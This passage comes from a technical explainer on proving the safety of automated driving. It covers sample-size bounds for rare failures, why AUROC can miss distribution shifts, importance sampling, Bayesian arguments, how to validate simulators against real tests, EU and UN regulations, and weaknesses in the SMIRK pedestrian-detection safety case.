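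Patel and Jung then counted each recorded sequence as one trial, because scans in the same sequence are not independent. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes remained decisive, all applicable and at the 10 per cent limit in nuScenes. Neither dataset was enough to show that the detector met or broke any of the three target limits. This is expected from the zero-failure bound, under which a limit of 1 per cent requires 299 independent sequences to select a threshold and another 368 to test it. Testing requires more because it uses an error probability of 2.5 per cent. The nuScenes data had 68 scenes for selection and 67 for testing. Each part contained between 9 and 12 rain scenes, and even 12 scenes without a failure can't show a limit below 26 per cent.

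Even the scenes may not be fully independent, since some come from the same continuous drive. A 1 per cent limit requires 667 rain sequences. At 20 seconds each, they add up to less than four hours of recording, but the team would have to collect them on hundreds of separate occasions rather than during one long drive through a storm.

### Why the separation score missed the change in rain

Engineers often judge an uncertainty indicator by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. These are the values for four transfers that produced not-applicable verdicts when Patel and Jung counted by scan:

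| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Share of wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

The score fell with distance but rose slightly in rain, where the detector made more errors. AUROC compares wrong with correct detections but does not depend on how many there are of each. Suppose a threshold accepts half of the correct detections and a tenth of the wrong ones in any weather. With 67 correct and 33 wrong detections, it accepts 33.5 correct and 3.3 wrong ones, so 9 per cent of the accepted detections are wrong. With 58 correct and 42 wrong, it accepts 29 and 4.2, and the wrong share rises to almost 13 per cent, although the AUROC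 is the same.

In rain, the wrong detections were also spread differently over the scans. The average share of wrong detections per scan rose from 9 to 17 per cent, while their share of all accepted detections rose only from 12 to 17 per cent. The per-scan average gives a scan with one accepted detection the same weight as a scan with twenty, so a single error in a nearly empty scan has a large effect on it.

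The result in the last row of the table has a different cause. The spatial indicator separated wrong from correct detections better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but all its values were lower on KITTI. A threshold set on nuScenes was therefore too lenient for KITTI, where it accepted about 25 per cent of wrong detections, compared with 8 per cent on nuScenes.

These results show that a good AUROC is no substitute for testing the limit itself, but they don't prove that rain caused the errors. The rain results come from 24 scenes whose human-written descriptions include the word "rain", and these scenes also differ from the clear ones in place and traffic.

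### How a detector can pass by rejecting almost everything

When wrong detections were counted by scan, the transferred thresholds that met the 1 per cent limit accepted at most 29 per cent of the correct detections, and some accepted hardly any. A threshold that accepts so few detections passes because a scan with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. If fewer than 1 per cent of scans contain an accepted detection, the detector meets the limit even if all those detections are wrong.

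Passing this way would be disastrous for a car that has to avoid other cars. Even before any threshold was applied, the ensemble found only 40 per cent of the labelled cars in nuScenes, compared with 86 per cent in KITTI. Patel and Jung trained the nuScenes networks for half the usual time, so a product should do better. They conclude that a safety case needs a second target for the share of real cars that reach the planning software, and that engineers should report every pass together with the share of correct detections it keeps. The second target needs its own independent sequences.

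### Testing only the encounters that matter

The invented risk budget allows one collision with a pedestrian in 10 million hours. Showing this directly would take 30 million hours of driving without such a collision. But the car can hit a pedestrian only in a dangerous encounter, which happens once every 1,000 hours in the example. If the team simulates only these encounters, it needs the 30,000 runs from the zero-failure bound, which take 83 hours at ten seconds each.

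Betschinske and colleagues call this the decomposition of hazardous behaviour. The frequency of encounters needs its own evidence, and the error probabilities of the two estimates add together. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the team could allow 2.5 per cent for each, which raises the number of runs to about 37,000. The team also has to use the upper end of its estimate of encounter frequency. The method fails if the car can cause harm outside the listed encounters, or if the system changes how often the car gets into them.

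A similar step works for harm from ghost braking. Suppose another car is close behind in one ghost braking out of ten, and its driver fails to react in half of those cases. A limit of one rear-end collision per million kilometres then allows one ghost braking per 50,000 kilometres, and the required test distance falls from 3 million kilometres to 150,000. This reduction depends entirely on the two estimates. For example, one in ten is much too low for a system that brakes for no reason mainly in dense traffic, where there is more often a car close behind.

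Teams can also measure the failure probability in each condition and weight it by exposure, as in the earlier rain example. This lets them record more fog than a car would meet in normal use and correct for it afterwards. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) did this for a YOLOv12 detector on a large set of American driving images. The detector found 65 per cent of 24,650 people overall, 65 per cent in clear daylight, 58 per cent on rainy nights, and 5 out of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The weighted average is the same as the overall figure, but by their measure it has 21 times as much uncertainty because it takes into account how little is known about the rare conditions.

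The method needs correct weights and a constant failure probability within each condition. Herd and colleagues warn that failures may cluster in part of a condition, such as people in dark clothes at night. Dividing the conditions further soon leaves too few trials in each, because ten properties with two values each already make 1,024 conditions. In one condition, a truck on a foggy night, the detector had a single trial and failed it. The method then estimates a detection rate of 33 per cent, mostly because of its starting assumption. It also gives zero weight to conditions that nobody has thought of.

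### Drawing dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to single runs. Testers draw dangerous cases more often than they occur and multiply each failure by the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the test. Suppose that heavy rain makes up 1 per cent of dangerous encounters and that the system misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in it. In 1,000 ordinary draws, about ten would be in heavy rain, and the testers would probably see no failure. If they draw heavy rain half of the time, they can expect ten failures in 500 rainy runs. Each counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, so the estimated failure probability is

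10 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0002,

which is correct if the system never fails in dry weather.

The estimate includes ten failures but is less precise than it looks, because a single failure in dry weather would count as 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 and multiply the estimate by eleven. The 500 dry runs without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above 0.6 per cent, which is 30 times the estimate. Importance sampling therefore saves runs only if the testers know where the failures are. If the system fails where they thought it was safe, they have fewer samples there than ordinary testing would have given them.

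*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a limited number of weighted samples. This helps with random sampling error but can't correct a wrong operational profile. Betschinske and colleagues add that a good sampling distribution is hard to find when there are many parameters, and that one developed for one system may not suit another.

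Finding failures is easier than estimating how often they occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two learning-based methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing found none. This is strong evidence against relying on a modest number of passed random tests. To estimate a failure rate from such failures, testers still need the importance weight of each one.

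*Subset simulation* divides a rare event into steps. For example, a car might come within 2 metres of a pedestrian in 5 per cent of encounters, within 1 metre in 4 per cent of those, and hit the pedestrian in 5 per cent of those closer encounters. Multiplying the three gives a 0.0001 probability of a collision per encounter. Testers can estimate each step with a few hundred runs, whereas estimating the collision probability directly would take tens of thousands. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners already use similar techniques but find them difficult when scenarios have many parameters. *Extreme value analysis* also uses near misses. It fits a curve to the most critical moments in ordinary driving and extends it to collisions. Betschinske and colleagues consider this one of the more promising methods, although the result depends heavily on how engineers measure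 closeness to a collision.

Both methods assume that near misses lead up to collisions. That is reasonable for a car that brakes slightly too late, but less so for a network that recognises almost everyone except people in one kind of clothing. SMIRK might stop 30 metres short of every businesswoman but drive into a road worker at full speed, with no near misses beforehand.

### Starting from a prior belief

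In *Bayesian* statistics, an assessor starts with a belief about the failure probability, the *prior*, and updates it with the test results. The method alone doesn't reduce the number of tests. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the number is again about 3/a. With Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, it falls to about 1.9/a, or 19,000 runs instead of 30,000 for a limit of 0.01 per cent, but only because this prior gives low rates more weight from the outset. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior until there is an accepted way to turn experience with earlier vehicles into a prior, because even a small change in the software can alter its behaviour.

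Few assessors could defend a complete prior anyway. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to automated cars, they state only a partial belief and take the most pessimistic prior compatible with it. In an example from Salako and Zhao, the assessor is 75 per cent sure that the failure probability is at most 0.001 per cent and wants confidence in a limit of 0.01 per cent. In the worst case, there is a 75 per cent chance that the probability is exactly 0.001 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that it is at the limit. If the runs are independent, these are the failure-free runs needed for 95 per cent confidence, depending on the initial belief:

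| Initial confidence in 0.001% | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the optimistic point that high initial confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible level. The table also shows the danger of this, since a sufficiently confident assessor needs no tests at all. Any argument about the evidence is then about the reasons for the assessor's confidence rather than the test results.

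Salako and Zhao then let the assessor doubt that the runs are independent, and find that after a certain point, further passes reduce confidence. A system with a 0.001 per cent chance of failing each run, independently of the others, has only a 37 per cent chance of passing 100,000 runs. A worse system would pass all 100,000 if it passed the first and every later run repeated that result. A very long perfect record therefore starts to favour the second explanation. The scenarios may be too easy, or the script that decides the verdicts may miss failures. In some cases, a few isolated failures would leave the assessor more confident than none.

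The effect disappears if the system might be free of faults, which is plausible for a simple shutdown device in a nuclear plant but not for a neural network. A team can reduce the doubt by running the same tests on a version with a known defect.

### Stopping early and borrowing other results

*Sequential tests* let a team examine the results after every failure and decide whether to accept the system, reject it or continue. The stopping rules account for these repeated checks, so a single failure no longer forces the team to start again, which Betschinske and colleagues see as the main benefit. With an error probability of 1 per cent, the shortest possible sequential test is shorter than the zero-failure test only if the team accepts a more than 92 per cent chance of rejecting a system that is good enough. Betschinske and colleagues also criticise an earlier proposal for comparing a barely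 acceptable system with a worse one, because a system below the required standard could then pass more often than the stated error probability.

Reusing old road recordings would save even more, but a new car often has different sensors in different positions, so the recordings would have to be converted to match. Betschinske and colleagues found no published method for showing that converted recordings can replace new ones, only a company's press release from 2021.

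Simulated runs can reduce the number of real tests a team needs if it has run some scenarios both in simulation and in reality. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates an average from a small number of real tests and corrects it with a large number of simulated ones. If the real sample contains unusually easy scenarios, the team can see this from the simulated results for the same scenarios and adjust the estimate. With very many simulated runs, the number of real tests needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. The team needs 19 per cent of the original number at a correlation of 0.9 and 75 per cent at 0.5.

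The scenarios in both sets must come from the conditions in which the car will drive. The method estimates averages, such as the mean of each drive's smallest time to collision, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, extreme events to other tests. The saving also depends on a correlation that a team can measure only by driving some of the scenarios in the real world.

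## Showing that the simulator can be trusted

Simulated tests can replace real ones only to the extent that their results agree. For SMIRK, nobody knows how well they agree, because the system has never driven outside Pro-SiVIC. Its 25 passes show how it responds to simulated people detected by a simulated camera and radar, in a car with simulated brakes. A manufacturer relying on such results for a real car would have to check each of these parts and then the virtual toolchain as a whole.

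### How a virtual toolchain can mislead

Real cameras bend straight lines near the edge of the picture, darken its corners, add grain and need time to adjust when the light changes. Ciuffo and colleagues list these among the effects to consider when validating a camera model. A simulator that leaves them out may produce images that are easier for a network than real ones, and so hide failures. SMIRK also has an advantage in its simulated tests because the team trained its network on images from the same simulator, Pro-SiVIC, so the training data included any peculiarity in how it draws people. A network trained on real photographs may instead fail in simulation by missing a person whom it would recognise on the street.

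SMIRK's radar is simpler still. In the simulation Borg and colleagues describe, all pedestrians share one radar signature and all other objects share another, so a small boy returns the same signal as a grown man. SMIRK examines the camera image only after the radar has detected something. If a real radar detected children later than adults, the car would brake later for them, and no SMIRK test could reveal it. Any software that used the radar signal to tell people from objects would also be right every time in this simulation, so the tests would overstate its accuracy.

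Ciuffo and colleagues sort radar and lidar models into three classes. A low-fidelity model reads the positions of objects straight from the simulator and at most removes those that are hidden or outside the sensor's field of view. A medium-fidelity model adds missed and false detections, as well as the effects of shape, material and weather. A high-fidelity model calculates the physical processes in the sensor from the three-dimensional scene. Ciuffo and colleagues want the highest fidelity in tests where perception is critical. A low-fidelity model may be good enough for checking how the car brakes once it has detected a person, but it can't show whether the car would have detected them.

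The vehicle model determines whether a timely brake command prevents the collision. In scenario 5, where SMIRK's car hit a running woman at almost its initial speed, either the radar model or the brake model could be at fault, and testing them separately would show which. The pedestrian model can also be unrealistic. SMIRK's pedestrians keep moving at a constant speed whatever the car does, whereas a real person might stop or jump back.

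Some toolchains also give different results when a tester runs the same scenario twice. The sensor models and the driving function may run in parallel, and small differences in timing can change which image the function processes. If SMIRK just missed an image and had to wait a tenth of a second for the next one, a car at 70 km/h would travel almost 2 metres in that time.

The European Commission requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to describe the variance of any model with random elements and to make sure they can repeat a run exactly. Engineers need exact repetition to find out why a run failed, but it can give a false sense of reliability. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian with three of ten random seeds, the starting values for the simulator's random numbers. A team that picks one of the ten at random has a 70 per cent chance of choosing a seed with which the car stops in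 time. If it keeps using that seed, it will see the car stop in every repeat. The team should vary the seed to measure the failure rate and fix it only to investigate a failure.

The driving function can also introduce variation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises an October 2026 proposal in which Japan lists reproducibility among the concerns about end-to-end driving models.

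### Running the same tests in two simulators

A simple way to look for such problems is to repeat the tests in a different simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), an earlier study led by SMIRK's first author, tested a pedestrian detection system in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators that model the physics of cars and sensors. The safety violations and the movements of the cars and pedestrians differed noticeably between the two, even though the scenarios were the same. The SMIRK team's use of an established commercial simulator therefore doesn't prove that its simulations are realistic.

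When two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which. Agreement is also limited evidence, because both may leave out the same thing. For example, if both drew reflective strips as ordinary white patches, neither would show a problem with the strips.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested a lane-keeping model in two general-purpose simulators and combined the results, giving priority to failures on which both agreed. The combination predicted the model's failures on a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator alone. Because the digital twin is also a simulation, the study doesn't measure how well the predictions hold on a road. Giving priority to shared failures helps developers avoid chasing false alarms, but it suits a safety case less well. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be the one that matters,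 so the team behind a safety case should explain every disagreement.

Scenes reconstructed from recorded drives reduce the difference in appearance between simulated and real images, but testers still have to measure what remains. *Lao Siji* closely reproduced another team's published scores, which shows that two teams can get the same answer from the same kind of simulator, but this doesn't show that the answer would be right on the road. Testers can check the simulator more directly by placing the virtual camera exactly where the real one was and comparing the network's detections in the rendered and original images.

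This check is possible only along the recorded route. If the tested model steers a metre to the left, the simulator must generate views that no camera recorded, so there is no original to compare them with. Lambertenghi and colleagues found with a real car that even original recordings can be a poor guide.

### From intended use to verified code

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on what it is used for, so a credibility assessment starts with the intended use. Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish four levels of use. At the lowest, engineers use the simulator only to develop the system and get to know it, and the results don't count towards approval. At the second, they explore the system's behaviour and select critical tests. At the third, simulation replaces some of the physical tests, and at the fourth, it replaces all of them. SMIRK's safety case uses simulation at the fourth level,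 which is harmless only because nobody will drive the car.

Ciuffo and colleagues base how closely an assessor should examine the simulator on two factors, how much the decision depends on the simulation and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. If there are no real-world tests of the system, no tests of a similar one and no other simulation, the decision depends entirely on the simulator. Because a wrong decision could also kill a pedestrian, such a simulator would need the full assessment.

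Next, the engineers write down their assumptions and what each one prevents them from claiming. For SMIRK, the list could begin like this:

| Assumption in the simulation | Claim that it rules out |
|---|---|
| All pedestrians have the same radar signature | The radar detects children as early as adults |
| Time apparently stops while the network computes | The car would still brake in time with a slower network |
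| Pedestrians ignore the car | The system brakes only when a person would not have stopped |
| Objects are plain grey solids | The network ignores bins, bushes and road signs |

The next step is to *verify* the simulator, which means checking whether it calculates what its designers intended. One method is to compare its output with an exact solution. For example, a car that brakes from 16 m/s at a constant 10 m/s² stops after 16² / (2 × 10) = 12.8 metres. A simulator advances in small time steps, and a simple one might reduce the car's speed at the start of each step, then move the car at the new speed for the whole step. The simulated car would stop after 12.0 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds, and after 12.72 metres with steps of 0.01 seconds.

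Both the step and the error shrink tenfold, the error from 80 to 8 centimetres, as the mathematics of this method predicts. If the error had fallen more slowly or not at all, there would probably be a mistake in the program. The test also shows that the coarser step alone makes the stopping distance 80 centimetres too short, even if the model's brakes and tyres are perfect. Ciuffo and colleagues note that the supplier of the simulation software usually verifies the code, but that whoever builds the toolchain has to estimate such numerical errors, because they depend on the toolchain's settings.

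A *sensitivity analysis* identifies the inputs that need to be measured most accurately. A car braking from 70 km/h at 10 m/s² with no delay stops in 18.9 metres. A brake delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1.9 metres, and reducing the deceleration to 9 m/s² adds 2.1 metres. The engineers therefore need accurate values for both inputs, whereas the colour of the simulated car does not affect the stopping distance.

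### Comparing the simulation with reality

*Validation* of the simulator means comparing its results with reality. The Commission lets manufacturers validate the models of sensors, vehicle and surroundings individually, in groups or as an integrated whole. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it necessary to test both the individual models and the whole for the highest credibility. Testing only the whole is risky because errors can cancel out. If the simulated radar reports a person a metre too late and the simulated brakes stop the car a metre too early, the car's final position is right. If the speed then changes and the two errors no longer match, the position will be wrong.

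The real tests used for validation should differ from those used for *calibration*, in which engineers adjust a model until it fits measurements. If they tune the brake delay until the simulated car stops in the right place from 40 km/h, a good fit at another speed, such as 60 km/h, would be much stronger evidence for the model than the fit at 40 km/h.

Ciuffo and colleagues describe two ways to compare simulated sensors with real ones. *Explicit* validation compares the raw output, for example by dividing the surroundings into a grid and checking whether the real and simulated lidar find the same cells occupied. *Implicit* validation runs the perception software on both outputs and compares the objects it detects. Implicit validation is more relevant for a neural network, because a difference that no person would notice can change what the network detects, and an obvious one may not matter.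 But the result holds only for the version of the network that was used, so the team has to repeat the comparison after retraining.

Whether a simulator looks accurate can also depend on the measure used. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend several measures, and some of them can hide the errors that matter for an emergency brake.

Before comparing two curves, such as the real and the simulated deceleration, engineers have to align them in time. A common method shifts the curves so that both reach a chosen value at the same moment, which removes any constant delay between them. If the simulated brakes respond a tenth of a second too soon, the aligned curves may match perfectly, although the real car needs 1.9 metres more than the simulated one to stop from 70 km/h. For an emergency brake, engineers should align the curves at the brake command instead.

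The Pearson correlation, another of the recommended measures, ignores differences in scale. A simulated speed that is always 10 per cent too low has a perfect correlation of 1 with the real speed. Because the published formula takes the absolute value, even a curve that rises whenever the real one falls can score 1. The Sprague–Geers measure, which Ciuffo and colleagues also describe, separates errors of size from errors of timing. Its size component is

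d = √(Σ simulated² / Σ real²) − 1,

where each sum runs over all the measured moments. For the speed that is 10 per cent too low, d = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which reveals the error.

Statistical tests need care too. Suppose engineers brake a real car from 70 km/h on a test track and find that it needs 0.6 metres more than in the simulation on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres (invented figures). They use a *t-test*, which starts from the assumption that the simulation is accurate and rejects it if

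t = average difference × √N / standard deviation

is too large for the number of tests N. With three tests, t is 3.5 and the usual limit is 4.3, so they can't reject the simulation. With ten tests, t is 6.3 and the limit 2.3, and they reject it. The error is the same in both cases. A team that relies on this test is more likely to confirm its simulator if it collects less evidence.

It is better to decide first how large an error is acceptable, and then to show that the simulator's error is smaller. The Commission requires manufacturers to justify the limit they choose. If the limit for the average error is 1 metre, ten tests show that the simulator meets it, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8 metres. Three tests do not show whether it does, because the interval then runs from −0.1 to 1.3 metres.

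The team needs real tests to justify avoiding real tests, which critics may call circular. The real tests are clearly worthwhile for brakes, because a few dozen measured stops can support thousands of simulated ones governed by the same physics. The objection is much stronger for rare perception errors. Even 299 track encounters without a miss would only rule out a miss rate above one in 100, while the invented risk budget allows one in 10,000. The track tests therefore could not show whether a simulated miss rate near the target was right, and the team would need other real evidence, such as recordings of many different people.

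### A pass margin for a stopping distance that may be too short

The Commission tells manufacturers to work out how uncertainty in their inputs and models affects the results, and to add safety margins accordingly. It distinguishes between uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge, which more measurements can reduce, and uncertainty caused by natural variation, which they cannot. An unknown brake delay is a lack of knowledge, while small differences between one stop and the next are natural variation.

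The ten invented track tests can provide a margin. The real car needed 0.6 metres more on average, but in some stops it needed more than that. If the differences follow a normal distribution, statisticians can calculate a limit that covers 95 per cent of stops with 95 per cent confidence. For ten tests, it is 2.91 standard deviations above the average:

0.6 + 2.91 × 0.3 = 1.47 metres.

The simulated stopping distance may therefore be about 1.5 metres too short. With the same average and spread, this figure would be 1.9 metres for five tests and 1.3 metres for thirty.

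Suppose the car has to stop at least 1 metre in front of the pedestrian. To be reasonably sure of this in reality, the team has to demand 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 metres in the simulation. The new limit changes these verdicts:

| Simulated distance to the pedestrian | Real outcome if the error is 1.5 m | Verdict without margin | Verdict with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | stops 1.5 m away | pass | pass |
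| 2 m | stops 0.5 m away | pass | fail |
| 1 m | hits the pedestrian | pass | fail |

In the last row, the car reaches the pedestrian when it still needs half a metre to stop. With braking at 10 m/s², its speed at that point is √(2 × 10 × 0.5) = 3.2 m/s, or about 11 km/h. SMIRK's scenario 4, in which the car braked from 68 km/h and stopped 3 metres short, would pass with the margin.

The engineers can also reduce the margin by correcting the simulator. The average error of 0.6 metres is known, so they can adjust the brake model to remove it. The margin then has to cover only the spread, and it falls to 2.91 × 0.3, or about 0.9 metres. But the engineers have now used the ten tests for calibration, so they need new track tests to show that the correction works.

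The 1.5-metre error applies only near the speed at which the team measured it. If the error comes from a brake delay, it is proportional to speed, so it would be about 0.75 metres at 35 km/h and 2.1 metres at 100 km/h. If it comes from brakes that are weaker than in the model, it is proportional to the square of the speed, so it would be about 0.4 metres at 35 km/h and 3.1 metres at 100 km/h. A fixed margin would be too strict at low speeds and too lenient at high ones, so the engineers have to find the cause or measure at several speeds.

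Whether the 1.5-metre margin is needed also depends on the criterion. A simulated stopping distance that is too short makes the simulation optimistic about missed pedestrians, so the margin is needed there. For a criterion against braking too early, such as a requirement that the car come within 20 metres of the pedestrian, the same error makes the simulation pessimistic, because the real car would come closer. The margin is unnecessary in that case.

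Extra distance can't compensate for an effect that is missing from the simulator. If a real radar fails to report a child, the car doesn't brake and a margin of 1.5 metres makes no difference. The team therefore also has to limit its claims to the range of conditions in which it compared the simulation with reality. Ten stops on a dry track are weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for a wet road, and separate tests on wet roads and at high speed don't cover high speed on a wet road. Ciuffo and colleagues ask manufacturers to state whether their simulated tests lie entirely within this range, partly outside it or completely outside it.

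### What the rules require

The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles make most of these steps mandatory. The manufacturer must document them in a "simulation handbook", store every version of the toolchain used to generate data for approval, and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. The Commission left these provisions unchanged when it amended the rules in March 2026.

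UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, provides the framework in which WP.29 makes its vehicle regulations. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that continuously help with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Its annex on virtual toolchains follows nearly the same steps, but mostly says "should" where the Commission says "shall". These are some of the differences:

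| Subject | EU rules for fully automated vehicles | UN Regulation No. 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the toolchain versions used | required | recommended |
| Scenarios outside those used for validation | the toolchain "will perform in the same manner" | there should be confidence that it will |
| Virtual and physical results disagree | the authority may run physical tests | the assessor may also ask for tests to be repeated, and the deviation needs an explanation |
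| Numerical limit for the simulator's error | none; the manufacturer must justify its own | none; the manufacturer should justify its own |

On the second point, the UN wording is more realistic, since no finite set of validation scenarios can guarantee how a simulator performs in the rest. On the last, Ciuffo and colleagues argue that there are too many kinds of virtual test for common limits to make sense. Two manufacturers can therefore use very different tolerances and both comply, so the assessor's judgement of their reasons is important.

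The newest rules, UN Regulation No. 185 from WP.29, cover automated driving more generally. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) states that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A parallel global technical regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to that agreement is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation into its national rules. A party that decides it cannot do so gives WP.29 the reason in writing.

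Much of the practical detail will be in a guidance document that is still a draft. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the May 2026 version, states that the guidance covers frameworks for simulation credibility but adds no new obligations. WP.29 could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the group responsible for testing proposed dropping its guidance on how to assess criticality, because none of the options found consensus, and pointed to older UN guidelines instead. This assessment determines how much scrutiny a simulator needs, so manufacturers and authorities may continue to apply different levels of scrutiny. Another proposal, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually,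 provided the tests are within the toolchain's scope and capability. An assessor who used the manufacturer's simulator would repeat any error in it, so at least some of these tests should be physical.

None of these regulations covers a function like SMIRK, which only brakes in an emergency. The consumer programme Euro NCAP (2024) has drafted a procedure that comes closer. The carmaker first compares its simulation with physical tests, in scenarios that include a child stepping out from behind an obstruction, and then predicts the car's results in other scenarios. Euro NCAP randomly selects some of these for physical tests and compares the measurements with the carmaker's virtual data. Random selection prevents the carmaker from offering only the scenarios that its simulator handles well. Comparing only verdicts could hide large errors, because a car that stops 10 metres short passes in both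 the simulation and the physical test even if the simulator is wrong by several metres.

ISO is also preparing a standard with criteria for assessing virtual test environments, though it leaves out the validation of individual sensor and vehicle models. In May 2026, participants at a workshop organised by France discussed extending virtual testing to other UN vehicle rules. According to UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), most participants wanted to build on the new automated driving regulation and keep virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones. They had not yet agreed on how to treat uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

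## Putting the results into the safety case and judging it

SMIRK's miss rate within 50 metres is 3.2 per cent, below the limit of 7 per cent, so the test report records a pass. The pass counts as evidence in the safety case only if an argument connects it to a safety claim.

### One branch of the argument

Besides claims and evidence, Goal Structuring Notation has symbols for four other elements. A *strategy* describes how the team divides a claim into smaller ones. *Context* gives facts readers need to understand a claim. An *assumption* is a statement the team accepts without proving it in this argument, and a *justification* gives the reason for a step.

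Borg and colleagues present SMIRK's argument in six diagrams, one for each stage of AMLAS. This is the path from the top claim to the miss rate, in simplified wording:

| Element | Content | Document behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements in the ODD | – |
| Context | What the system, the component and the ODD are | the three descriptions |
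| Assumption | The hazard analysis led to the right safety requirements | requirements allocated to the component |
| Strategy | Treat missed pedestrians and ghost braking separately | machine-learning safety requirements |
| Claim | The component identifies pedestrians when the TTC is below 4 seconds | – |
| Strategy | Divide this into performance and robustness requirements | machine-learning safety requirements |
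| Claim | The component misses pedestrians in at most 7 per cent of images within 50 metres | – |
| Strategy | Show this by testing | justification: formal proof methods are less mature for such a complex network |
| Claim with evidence | The measured miss rate is within the limit | verification results |
| Claim with evidence | The verification data are sufficient | verification log |
| Claim with evidence | The test platform represents the platform in operation | verification log |
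| Claim with evidence | The testers worked independently of the developers | verification log |

Only the miss rate, 3.2 per cent, was measured. If nobody in the images resembled the people on the road, that figure would still be correct for the images, but it would not apply to the road.

AMLAS prescribes 34 artefacts. Six are argument templates and six are the finished arguments. The other 22 include descriptions, requirements, the three data splits, the trained model, the test results and four logs. The logs record how the team generated the data, trained the model and tested it, and which errors the team found.

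The links between these documents help an assessor find the cause of a bad result, such as the cage's frequent rejection of the road worker. The SMIRK team published a matrix that links its requirements for the component to its requirements for the data. The matrix links the limit on misses to a single data requirement, that the data include "all types of pedestrians" in the ODD. The eight figures together satisfy this requirement, but the development data contain no road worker and no child. The team could therefore meet the requirement and still train the cage without any images of work clothes.

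The matrix does not link the limit on five-image sequences to any data requirement, so the team did not have to check that its data were suitable for measuring consecutive misses.

SMIRK's six finished arguments are little more than lists of documents. The list for the verification stage contains the requirements, the data and the model, but omits the verification results and log, although the accompanying text cites both as evidence. A careful reader can fill this gap, but a program that follows the links to find which claims a new test result affects would miss the connection.

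### Where an assessor should attack the argument

The link between requirement and hazard is the weakest, because the argument starts from the assumption that the safety requirements are right. AMLAS allows this because it leaves hazard analysis to the wider safety process. An assessor of the whole car, however, has to examine that process too, including how it accounts for people the radar misses.

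Definitions can also hide a hazard. Borg and colleagues count braking for an animal as ghost braking, because they expect another system in the car to handle large animals. In a car without that system, a collision with a moose would count as correct behaviour. In May 2026, an organisation proposed to a group of UN experts that the definition of other road users include animals. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

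An assessor should also check whether a safeguard against one hazard makes another worse. In SMIRK's argument, the safety cage is meant to prevent ghost braking and to deal with errors in operation. When the cage rejects an object, the "acceptable system response" is not to brake and to leave control to the driver. That is correct if the object is a pyramid, but if the cage rejects the road worker, SMIRK fails to brake for a pedestrian, which is the missed-pedestrian hazard.

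The team set no acceptable frequency for either hazard, so the link between threshold and acceptance criterion is missing. The argument instead supports the requirements with a formal inspection, which cannot show that 7 per cent is safe enough. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the specification separately, each from an assigned perspective, and compared their findings two weeks later. The inspection was useful because it added the requirement to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, which is the one the road worker's results call into question.

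To judge whether the test represents the ODD, the assessor can start with who appears in it. The team designed its data to resemble fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, with somewhat more women for fairness:

| Group | Share of deaths | Share of all SMIRK data | Share of the verification figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and young adults | 12% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Men | 57% | 50% | 33% |
| Women | 31% | 37.5% | 33% |

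The resemblance is absent from the verification data, on which the verdict depends. Fatal accidents are also a questionable model, because they reflect both whom cars encounter and who is likely to die when hit. The published verification log covers the metric, the slices and the testers' independence but does not compare the test platform with the operational one. The omission is acceptable for SMIRK, which operates only in the simulator. For a real car, this one row of the argument would require validating the entire virtual toolchain.

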